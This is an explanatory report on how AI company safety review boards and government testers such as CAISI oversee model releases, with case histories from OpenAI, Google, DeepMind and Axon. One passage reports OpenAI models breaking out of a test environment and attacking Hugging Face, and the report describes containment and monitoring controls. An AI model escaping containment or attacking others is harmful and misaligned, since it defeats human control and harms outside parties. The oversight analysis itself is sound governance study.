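# Safety review boards at AI companies and the capacity of governments to oversee AI

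## What safety review boards and government testers are meant to do

A safety review board examines an AI product for risks and advises on, or decides, whether to release it. Companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) have set up such boards under many names, such as council, committee, advisory group and trust. Governments have set up their own testing centres, which examine the same models for dangerous abilities, often before customers can use them.

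The concerns behind these bodies have changed. In 2019, O'Brien and Lerman reported for the Associated Press, in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, that companies were responding to concerns about biased facial recognition, lost jobs and military use. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for its most capable models, reviewers look for "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

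### From a trained model to a public release

GPT-5.6, a family of three OpenAI models released to the public on 9 July 2026, is a useful example because both the company and the US government reviewed it. It was the first American frontier model cleared through a federal review, according to Stan's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the company's part of the process. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, but Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) described the same division of roles in November.

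Safety staff first run automated tests for three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattack, and the ability to speed up AI research itself. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, and give it the best supporting tools available, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI sets two thresholds. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and the company must have adequate safeguards in place before releasing it. A "Critical" model opens a new kind of route to severe harm, and needs safeguards while it is still in development. The staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. A separate Safeguards Report describes the planned protections, with evidence of how well they work and an estimate of the remaining risk. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity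 and in biological and chemical risk, and as below High in self-improvement. Staff at this stage can write an unfavourable report or raise a formal concern, but they cannot hold the model back.

Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders. Its members can determine whether the model has crossed a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study in which outside specialists probe the model. They then judge the safeguards, and either recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the protections inadequate and propose others. The group can only advise against a release. The chief executive, or a person he designates, decides whether to release the model and accepts any remaining risk. He can also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster" under the framework.

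OpenAI's board may reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release.

The government reviewed GPT-5.6 next. In early June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for review 30 days before release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities, and at the officials' request it began with a preview for a small group of partners. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, ran further tests. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director took part. Stan reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company made "many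 changes" during the talks.

A regulator, meaning a public body with legal power to forbid a release, would be the last body that could stop one. There was no regulator in the ordinary sense for GPT-5.6. The Commerce Department approved the release, but American officials were deciding such cases one by one, without a fixed framework, according to Mint's *OpenAI set for broad GPT-5.6 rollout after US govt nod*. The European Union, by contrast, has a standing supervisor, the EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission and oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act.

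All of these checks control whether a model reaches customers, but a model can do damage before then. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published that November, therefore starts the controls earlier, with containment during research. Alignment tests and close monitoring follow while staff use the model internally, and protections against misuse apply once the public has it. A board that oversees models only from public release onward does not cover research or internal use.

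### Testing a model and forbidding its release

CAISI examines models under agreements with the companies. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently gave it versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that it could measure the models' underlying abilities. CAISI described the expected result as "voluntary product improvements". Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that no law requires the companies or the rest of the federal government to act on what CAISI finds. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also lacks direct regulatory powers.

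The government used its power to compel that June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, to keep all foreign nationals from using its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had to block access for everyone to comply. Transformer attributed the order to a contest for influence among people close to the president. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, with little effect on the outcome. If that account is right, the officials with authority over the model made little use of what the testers knew about it, and the testers had no authority themselves.

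Accounts of CAISI's part in the GPT-5.6 decision differ. Stan and Engadget described a review that went through CAISI, while Transformer called its involvement peripheral. Both can be true, since CAISI could have run the tests without making the decision. It is also unclear how voluntary the process felt to OpenAI. OpenAI said this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users and cyber defenders, but that it went along because this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks. The order against Anthropic in the same month probably made refusing look riskier.

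In other industries, one agency often both tests products and sets safety standards. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) drew a comparison with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, whose researchers crash-test cars, publish the data and set national safety standards.

### Four kinds of company body

An outside advisory panel is made up of people who do not work for the company, which may ignore their recommendations. For example, Google's eight-member council of 2019 was meant to help guide how the company used AI in its products.

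On an internal release board, staff or executives review particular models before release. OpenAI's SAG is one example, and another is the Deployment Safety Board (DSB), which Microsoft and OpenAI set up jointly to review OpenAI's most capable models. Members of such a board can see the test results and question whoever produced them, but they usually answer to the executive who wants to release the model.

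A committee of directors has legal authority over management, which staff lack. Much depends on who sits on it. When OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, the members included chief executive Sam Altman, CIO Dive reported. That September it became an independent committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

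The fourth kind is a trust that appoints directors, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. The trustees do not review models, but the directors they choose might one day have to block a model's release. It is not certain that such a decision would reach the directors. Stokel-Walker found that Anthropic's share prospectus did not make clear who has the final say over releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model.

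### Research teams are a different thing

News reports often mention these boards together with the safety research teams that OpenAI has broken up, but those teams did not approve products. The Superalignment team worked on keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. The AGI Readiness team studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks), and worried especially about a few companies holding most of the world's AI capability. Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former member of AGI Readiness, as a witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI. She testified in May 2026 that the company told her at the end of 2024 that it would dissolve the team. She said the mission would be hard to achieve "without that kind of work being done".

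The Mendocino Voice (2026), which covered the hearing, gave the same end-of-2024 date for Superalignment's disbanding. That date cannot be right, because Quartz reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had disbanded Superalignment before announcing the SSC that May.

Losing a research team can still weaken a review board, because the board needs someone to produce the evidence it reads. The first version of OpenAI's framework gave that job to the Preparedness team, which wrote regular reports for the SAG and collected proposed safeguards from other teams, including Superalignment. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had shut the Preparedness team down at the end of July, but OpenAI denied this. Neither disputes that separate leaders are responsible for biological risk and cyber risk, as *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes. OpenAI says these leaders all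 report to its head of safety. If the Financial Times is right, the SAG now depends on several teams for evidence that one team used to compile.

### Why companies want a board, and what pulls against it

The most obvious reason for a company to set up a safety review board is expertise, since few executives can judge for themselves whether a model would help someone make a pathogen. Another is trust, and OpenAI openly says it wants the public, governments and its industry peers to believe that it follows its own policy. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who had agreed to serve on Google's 2019 council, pointed to liability, since a company wants to be able to show that it tried to build its products properly. She did not think the council was for show. Ben Wagner, an AI researcher, called the whole trend "ethics-washing", by which he meant imitating ethical conduct for ends such as avoiding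 regulation.

A company can have more than one of these motives, and a board created for public relations may still catch a problem. But the company gets much of the reputational benefit when it announces the board, before the members have reviewed anything. After that, the board is mostly a burden to the company. Liz O'Sullivan, who had left an AI company over its military work, told O'Brien and Lerman that firms whose oversight bodies cannot restrain them seem to be "doing it for the press of it all".

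OpenAI's rules also reflect commercial pressure. They ask the SAG to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". They also allow the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar ones, but only if OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Even with these conditions, the clause lets a rival's conduct lower the standard that reviewers apply. Directors face this pressure too. Many directors of OpenAI's non-profit also sit on the board of its commercial company, and Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

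### Four ways to sideline a review

Sidelining means making a review ineffective. A company can bypass the board, withhold information from it, overrule it or dissolve it.

A company bypasses reviewers when it never submits a product to them. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer, opposing Altman in the lawsuit, claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk's side, said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His point holds whatever happened in this case, because a harmless result does not show that the review process worked.

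Withholding information from a board is harder to spot, because the meetings go on as usual. Natasha McCauley, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, testified about her time on the board: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us."

A chief executive can overrule a board within the rules, as when he or she rejects advice from the SAG. People with no formal authority over a board can also overrule it. OpenAI's directors fired Altman on 17 November 2023, but employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. An independent review attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not a safety concern, so this was not a failed safety veto. It does show that a board's legal power may achieve little when staff and investors oppose the directors who use it.

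Dissolving a board is at least visible to the public, as when Google closed its council a little more than a week after forming it. Outsiders may never learn of the other three unless someone keeps a record and is free to disclose it.

### Five questions to ask of any body

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) identifies five choices for a company setting up a board: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they bind, and its resources. Someone judging an existing body needs to ask what happens when a particular product comes up for release. The list below gives questions for this purpose, with the answers for the SAG from OpenAI's 2025 framework.

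1. Who appoints it? The chief executive or his delegate picks the members, for one-year terms, and the chair.
2. What must come before it? Every new frontier model meant for outside release, along with major internal agents and significant changes to existing models. The SAG settles doubtful cases.
3. What is it told? It receives the Capabilities Report and, where a model needs safeguards, the Safeguards Report. Company staff write both, though the group may seek independent opinions.
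4. What happens when it says no? The chief executive can go ahead anyway, and the board of directors can reverse him.
5. Who outside learns of it? OpenAI undertakes to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a model, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. The SAG's own recommendation is not on the list of things to publish, although employees may ask for a summary.

On paper, the group can see a great deal but cannot stop anything by itself. The same questions about access and authority apply to a government tester. Funding and staffing are an additional concern, since a public body may have full authority to examine a model without employing anyone qualified to do it.

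| Body | Kind | Began | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's outside council | Outside advisory panel | March 2019; closed April 2019 | Advice only |
| Deployment Safety Board | Internal release board (Microsoft and OpenAI) | In place by 2023 | Reviews OpenAI's most capable models |
| Safety Advisory Group | Internal release board (OpenAI) | 2023 | Recommends; the chief executive decides |
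| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Trust that appoints directors (Anthropic) | 2023 | None directly; appoints four of seven directors |
| Safety and Security Committee | Committee of directors (OpenAI) | May 2024; independent from September 2024 | Can require changes or halt a release |
| CAISI | Government tester (US) | 2023, as the AI Safety Institute; CAISI from June 2025; CAISSI from autumn 2026 | None; tests by agreement |
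| UK AISI | Government tester (UK) | 2023 | None; tests and reports |
| EU AI Office | Regulator (EU) | 2024 | Supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act |

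## Appointing outside advisers: the boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon

Google, its British subsidiary DeepMind, and Axon, the American company that makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, each set up an outside advisory board between 2014 and 2019, choosing its members and deciding what they could do. Google closed its council before the first meeting. Axon's board helped shape the company's products for about four years, until the chief executive announced a plan without consulting the members and most of them resigned.

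### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) on 26 March 2019. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* reports that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, had promised a council the year before, after Google's work on a Pentagon drone project became public. Google stopped that work and published AI principles. The council's job was to advise on hard cases under those principles.

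Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) named the members:

- Alessandro Acquisti, a behavioural economist who studies privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics
- William Joseph Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- Dyan Gibbens, chief executive of the drone company Trumbull
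- Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank
- De Kai, a researcher in language processing

The members of Google's board were to meet four times in 2019, starting in April, to consider problems such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning. *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (Piper, 2019) also lists military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states among the board's topics. Google planned to publish a report summarising the discussions, and members could share general lessons in their own work.

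If the council had met, its members could have debated these questions and told Google what they thought. In its announcement, Google did not promise to show them unreleased products, follow their advice or explain any decision to reject it.

Within days, a group of Google employees began a public campaign to remove James, whom they described as "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant". They said the argument for including her was diversity of thought. The number of staff who signed their petition is unclear. Inquirer Technology's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported more than 2,300 signatures from academics, Google employees and others, while The Week reported nearly 2,500 and described them all as employees. One member of the council had already resigned, and the choice of a drone executive had revived the worry about military work.

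Google ended the council on 4 April. It said that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted", and that it would find other ways to get outside opinions.

In *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, MIT Technology Review asked roughly a dozen specialists what had gone wrong. Irina Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said Google had named the members without explaining how it chose them. Ellen Pao, founder of the diversity group Project Include, thought Google had made a huge mistake by not telling the members who their colleagues would be. The philosopher Patrick Lin objected that the council had only one philosopher, which he likened to a law council with only one lawyer.

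Published criteria would probably not have settled the argument over James, because her opponents objected to her views and Google had apparently wanted a range of views. But if Google had consulted its staff and the other members before announcing the names, it would have heard the objections while it could still change the list. Once the dispute was public, Google could keep James, drop her or close the council, and it chose the last.

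### DeepMind's undisclosed ethics board

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $600 million. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, Lin and Selinger (2014) wrote that DeepMind had insisted on an ethics board as part of the sale. Later that year, 9to5Google reported that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis was setting up an ethics board to consider the dangers of AI (*DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*).

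Little else is known about this board. According to The Guardian, the public learned of it through a leak. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed but would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The Guardian asked DeepMind and Google about it several times over the following years and received one on-the-record answer.

Because the board was secret, outsiders could not tell whether it was doing anything, so it gave the public no reason to trust DeepMind more. It could still have given good advice, and secrecy might have made its members more candid.

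DeepMind's founders also wanted more independence from Google and sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those non-profit groups use. In 2021 Hassabis told staff that those negotiations were over. He said that an ethics board of mostly senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which summarised a Wall Street Journal report. It is not clear how this board related to the one from 2014, which the founders may have wanted as a way to protect their research from Google.

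### The independent reviewers at DeepMind Health

DeepMind took a far more open approach in its health business, which it launched in February 2016 to build software for British hospitals. Its best-known product was Streams, an app that alerted doctors and nurses to signs of acute kidney injury, a sudden and often symptomless loss of kidney function. Streams did not use AI at the time, though other DeepMind Health projects applied machine learning to eye scans and radiotherapy planning.

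DeepMind knew that people would worry about a Google subsidiary handling patient records, so it appointed nine outside reviewers when it launched DeepMind Health. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, chose them personally. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, said the company wanted people "who could be angry and critical". The reviewers elected their own chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament.

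The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described terms that few advisory boards get. Members signed no non-disclosure agreement and could talk to the press whenever they liked. They set their own agenda, and their only obligation was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the excess.

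The panel used the money to check what the company told it. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies*, Huppert recalled that the panel hired a security firm to examine everything from Streams's code to the physical security of the data centre, then published the firm's full report, including a few minor failings. Ergonomics consultants working for the panel found that clinicians could not use the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves.

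The most serious question was whether DeepMind had more control over patient data than the law allowed, as critics argued. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had given DeepMind the data for testing Streams. The panel commissioned an opinion from its own lawyers, who concluded that DeepMind had not broken the law. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces British data protection law, ruled that the hospital had broken the law, but agreed with the panel's lawyers that DeepMind had only processed the data on the hospital's behalf. Huppert wrote that the panel would have published the opinion whatever its conclusion.

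DeepMind began working with the Royal Free in July 2015, seven months before the panel existed, so the reviewers came to this problem late. Their later advice had a clearer effect. The panel's second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018) noted that DeepMind had fixed or planned to fix the security flaws, and that two new hospital contracts were on its website. The largest change was in how the company consulted the public. It had formed a group of more than 50 patients and carers and held events with them, but the reviewers still found no firm plan for following up.

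In that second report, the reviewers also asked what would happen if Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do. Most of the commitments the panel oversaw went beyond what the law required, so a new chief executive or an order from the owner could undo them. They recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments last through such a change.

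Later that year DeepMind moved its health business to Google. *Google Merges DeepMind Health App With Other AI Efforts* (Kahn, 2018) quoted Julia Powles, a New York University researcher and longstanding critic, who called the move "trust demolition" because DeepMind had repeatedly promised that patient data would never go to Google. The panel also closed. DeepMind said the reviewers had been a governance structure for "DeepMind Health as a UK entity" (BIIA, *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*). According to Huppert, the research went back to DeepMind and the hospital products went to Google Health, and neither set up anything equivalent.

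Huppert considered the results "a mixed bag". He thought the panel had improved how DeepMind Health worked, but had not lasted long enough, or become well known enough, to show the public that the company deserved its trust. He was judging his own panel, but the published audits and DeepMind's written replies support his view that it improved the company's work.

### Axon's board and facial recognition

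Axon launched its AI ethics board in April 2018. Rick Smith, the founder and chief executive, said then that the company was not developing facial recognition but had it "under active consideration", according to IAPP's *Advocates urge Axon to abandon facial recognition consideration*. *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology* (Segarra, 2018) reported that the board faced opposition before its first meeting. In Upturn's *Letter to Axon's AI Ethics Board on Face Recognition and Body-Worn Cameras*, 42 civil rights, technology and privacy groups urged the members to declare some products "categorically unethical to deploy", first among them software that would identify people in live video from an officer's camera.

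The members of Axon's board included specialists in computer science, privacy, policing and civil liberties. One of them was Barry Friedman, who runs the Policing Project at New York University's law school. From 2019 his organisation ran the board's meetings, did its research and wrote up its reports, according to the Policing Project's *Axon AI Ethics Board*. This gave the board a staff who did not work for Axon.

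The board published its first report in June 2019, after a year of meetings and research. It concluded that facial recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras, and was especially concerned that it worked less well for some races, ethnicities and genders than for others. Axon agreed the same day to keep facial recognition off its products, according to Policing Project's *Responding to call from ethics board, leading producer of police body cameras* (2019). Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras* reported that the board also set two conditions for any future use. It would not endorse a system that users could completely customise, and it thought no police force should adopt the technology before an open and democratic local process.

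The board's influence on Axon's decision is hard to measure. Smith said that without it "we may have moved forward" before understanding what could go wrong, according to *Taser maker won't use facial recognition bodycams*, an unsigned copy of a news report. But in 2018 Axon had no body camera with facial recognition in development, and it faced organised opposition to building one. It gave up only a possible future product, and only temporarily. According to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), the stated reason was that the technology "is not yet reliable enough", which left Axon free to reconsider as accuracy improved.

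The second report was about automated licence-plate readers, cameras that record the number plates of passing cars. The ALI Adviser's *As Axon Eyes Entry into ALPR Market* reports that Axon was considering entering that market and that the board called for regulation of the whole industry. Members later credited the company with promoting legislation to control the readers. They also said Axon had withdrawn a new tool for collecting social media data after they objected, and had set up a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products.

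Those claims come from the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), in which nine members explained why they were leaving. By then they had no reason to flatter Axon, so their account of its earlier cooperation is fairly strong evidence.

### The Taser drones

Axon first raised the idea of a drone armed with a Taser more than a year before the resignations. It proposed that police use the drone only to disarm someone an officer might otherwise shoot. Board members worried that police would misuse the drone and use force more often, and that the harm would fall mostly on communities already heavily policed. In the spring of 2022 they voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. They knew Axon could go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

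In May, gunmen carried out mass shootings in Buffalo, New York, and at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, Smith announced that Axon was starting to develop a drone for schools and other public places. Under the concept described in *The CEO behind Taser proposed installing shock-drones to stop school shootings* (Barrett, 2022), Axon would install drones in ceilings, inside cases resembling smoke detectors. A teacher would press a panic button, and a trained pilot would fly the drone at the attacker by remote control. The plan also relied on live surveillance of the buildings, which the board had warned Axon against for years.

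The board had never considered drones as an answer to mass shootings. Friedman said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* that he had "begged" Smith not to go public before consulting the members, which the board's operating principles required. The nine who resigned accepted that their role was advisory, and Axon had rejected their advice before. They objected that the company had announced a much broader plan without asking them, while they were urging it not to rush.

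On 5 June, Smith said Axon was pausing the project. The nine members published their resignation statement the next day. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) put the board's size at 13, while Barrett and The Markup put it at 12. The vote accounts for 12 people, so any thirteenth member did not vote for either side.

Smith defended the announcement by saying he had meant it to start a conversation. He regretted that some members had withdrawn "before we heard or had a chance to address their technical questions". That is hard to reconcile with the fact that the members had discussed the armed drone for more than a year and had told Axon which controls they wanted. His point is fairer for the school plan, but that plan was new to the members because he had announced it without consulting them.

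The vote against the pilot did not stop Axon from announcing something larger, but the company paused within three days, once the dispute became public. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but there was also a wider backlash, and it is impossible to say how much each mattered. A board member can resign only once, and the resignations left Axon without most of the people who had examined the idea in detail.

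### Axon after the resignations

The former members continued their work without the company, and in January 2023 they published a report on Taser drones. They recommended that a human always make the decision to use force, that the drones meet thresholds for accuracy and safety, and that police get approval from local lawmakers first.

Axon meanwhile continued to pursue the idea. In April 2023 it said it saw opportunities for robots with "less-lethal" weapons, though the work was still at an early stage. In July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone and ground-robot company that had already developed a device to distract people with a noise as loud as a rifle shot. Axon told The Markup that year that it had no Taser drone for sale and was still studying where one would be most useful.

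The Jubitz Family Foundation, an Axon shareholder, asked other shareholders to vote to end the programme, arguing that the company had not sought meaningful advice before announcing it. Axon replied by defending the technology, estimating that a better handheld Taser, combined with drones and robots, might avert up to 72% of fatal police shootings. The Markup asked for the analysis behind that figure, but Axon did not share it. An ethics board with access to company data could have checked the estimate.

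In September 2022 Axon set up a successor, the Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, made up of academics and community leaders. Axon called it independent, but an Axon executive vice president led it, and it advised on "a limited number of products per year". The Markup found neither public reports from the council nor a copy of its operating principles on Axon's website. Axon would not make members available for interviews and did not answer directly when asked whether the council was advising on the drones.

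### The case for and against advisory boards

Advisers can influence a product before it exists. The members who resigned from Axon's board said that serving on it had let them see what the company was considering making, so they could warn the public and legislators. A regulator often learns of a product only when it goes on sale. Huppert said that the law can only set a minimum, and that he wanted a way to push companies beyond it. DeepMind's Dominic King said in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better".

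Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University told MIT Technology Review that serving on an ethics board is "nobody's day job", so members have only occasional, general conversations. The technology writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any advisory panel's recommendation blocking what the market demands. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project who worked with Axon's board, objected to relying on companies to set up the bodies that address the harms of their own products.

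Jones's point fits Google's plan for four meetings a year, but Axon's and DeepMind Health's boards had staff and money for research and produced detailed work. Greenfield's claim is too strong, because Axon did withdraw a tool and set aside facial recognition. But Axon had not committed to facial recognition when it took that advice, whereas Smith had been promoting drones in schools since at least 2019, when he described them in a book. Advice seems to work best while executives are undecided, though this is only a guess from so few cases. A board that opposes a project the chief executive already wants will probably be overruled, and the cases that matter most for safety are likely to be of this kind.

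Ryan Calo, a law professor who resigned from Axon's board, concluded that "law needs to be a backstop". Huppert also thought there was a very strong case for stronger legislation, so the two men partly agree. At the Royal Free, a regulator and the panel did different jobs. The regulator ruled that the hospital had broken the law, and the panel had the app's code audited and the results published.

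### What to settle before the board first meets

Schuett and colleagues found only limited work on how to design an ethics board in practice. The experience of the boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon suggests that a company should put four things in writing at the start: who the members are and how it chose them, when it must consult them, what they may publish, and how the board can end.

If a company publishes its advisers' names and the criteria for choosing them, outsiders can look for conflicts of interest and judge the choice. It also helps to decide who picks the replacements. Under terms that DeepMind Health and its reviewers agreed by 2018, the panel's chair and a company representative would nominate new members, but a DeepMind executive had the final say. The same terms introduced a fee of £6,157 a year. Members had first worked unpaid as a sign of independence, but the workload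 was heavy, and some lost money by serving. They considered asking a foundation to pay instead, but decided that a modest fee from the company was better than a panel open only to people who could afford to work unpaid.

A right to be consulted needs a clear trigger. Axon's operating principles required consultation, but Smith announced the school drones anyway, and the board's members could only protest or leave. A stronger rule would give the board a set number of days before any public announcement and treat a new use of an already reviewed product as a new product. It could also require the company to disclose whether it had consulted the board and what the board advised. The board still could not stop an announcement, but the public would know if the chief executive had ignored the board.

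Reviewers who are free to publish may be told less. DeepMind Health's reviewers had signed no confidentiality agreement, so they could speak freely, but Huppert found that the company could not tell them about matters at Alphabet or with some other organisations where such an agreement was required. Reviewers of an unreleased AI model would face the same problem with security flaws and trade secrets. One compromise is to keep specified technical details confidential while leaving members free to publish their conclusions. DeepMind's reviewers also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, so that it could respond. That is reasonable as long as the company cannot use the time to block publication.

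Where the reports are kept also matters. By 2023, Axon's website no longer carried its former board's recommendations, and the old address led to Smith's letter about pausing the drones. Readers can still find the reports through Policing Project's *Reports of the Axon AI Ethics Board*, because an outside organisation produced them and kept its own copies.

Protection from dissolution is the hardest of the four to get. Google ended its council with a note on its website, and a reorganisation ended DeepMind Health's panel. A company could sign a contract that fixes the board's term, binds the parent company and any later owner of the product, and sets money aside for a final public report. None of these companies is known to have done so. Such a contract would make closing the board slower and more expensive than responding to it, but it would not force anyone to listen. That would require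 giving the board the power to block releases.

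## Deciding which releases need review: the Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board

A safety board can block only the releases that reach it. Since 2024, journalists and witnesses have described three occasions on which someone bypassed Microsoft and OpenAI's joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB), tried to bypass it, or claimed an approval it had not given. The evidence is good for one and patchy for the other two.

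### How the board was meant to work

Microsoft (2023) described the board in a statement of its AI safety policies prepared for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Microsoft and OpenAI set up the board's processes in 2021, when no law required a review. They agreed that the board would review models that reached certain levels of ability, called "capability thresholds". The review would come before a model's first release or its "downstream deployment" in another product, such as Microsoft's search engine Bing.

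For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. The documents covered adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and evaluations by outsiders where the companies thought them appropriate. The review also included "model capability discovery", which meant finding out what the model could do. Microsoft then reviewed the model again on its own, this time inside the finished product, where engineers could add protections such as filters and measure how well they worked. Microsoft said the companies had used the joint process on several frontier models, including GPT-4.

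Microsoft also had people whose job was to settle hard cases. Its product groups had staff assigned to responsible AI, and above them was a Responsible AI Council led by the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott. An engineer on the Bing team who was unsure whether a trial needed review would have had someone to ask.

If a review is partly a way of finding out what a model can do, a capability threshold requires someone to guess the answer before deciding whether the model needs a review. The threshold also gives little guidance on a cheaper version of a model the board has already seen, or on a new feature for it. The companies may have addressed such cases in the thresholds themselves, but Microsoft did not include the thresholds in its statement.

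The board's members, voting rule and records are not public. Microsoft did not explain how long a review took, or whether one company could go ahead if the other objected. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in a sworn pretrial deposition that the safety board's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto's (2026) live coverage of the trial for The Verge.

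The board's fate is also unclear. Microsoft wrote in October 2023 that it expected the process to evolve. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's own Safety Advisory Group reviews new models and its chief executive makes the decision. If the joint board still meets, its role in that process is not obvious.

### The India test

In 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without their knowledge. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026), Microsoft did not have clearance from the DSB, and OpenAI had advised against the test. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, summarised an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, for which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz conducted more than 100 interviews and obtained internal documents.

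OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident. According to a New Yorker account quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the AI blogger thezvi, Tasha McCauley, then a director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked her whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had just briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher at the time, told the magazine that the incident "just was kind of completely ignored".

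It is less clear who at OpenAI knew about the test, and when. Madhyamam reported that OpenAI had advised against it, but also that OpenAI's leadership did not know of it at the time. Both could be true if the advice came from more junior staff, or if the leaders heard about the proposal but not that Microsoft had gone ahead. This affects how one judges Altman, because leaving out the test would be much worse if he had known about it for weeks than if he had barely heard of it.

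In June 2024, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw told The New York Times that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4, but the company later confirmed that they had. According to Madhyamam, the confirmation came after the New Yorker investigation, though the exact date is uncertain. If that timing is right, almost two years passed between the denial and the confirmation.

Microsoft's confirmation makes the India test the best established of the three episodes, because Microsoft had the most reason to deny it. But the company confirmed only which model it had used. It is not known to have accepted that the test needed a review, or that OpenAI had objected. The test appears to have come after the board's review process began, which Microsoft itself dates to 2021.

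The denial may have been an honest mistake. If so, Microsoft's records of which model answered which users were so poor that its own spokesman got the facts wrong. A review board would need those records to find out whether anyone had skipped a review.

Microsoft's statement that GPT-4 went through the joint process can also be true. The board could have reviewed the finished model before its public launch in March 2023 but missed the trial a few months earlier. Microsoft did not mention the trial when it described the board, so someone reading the statement in 2023 would not have learned about the trial from it.

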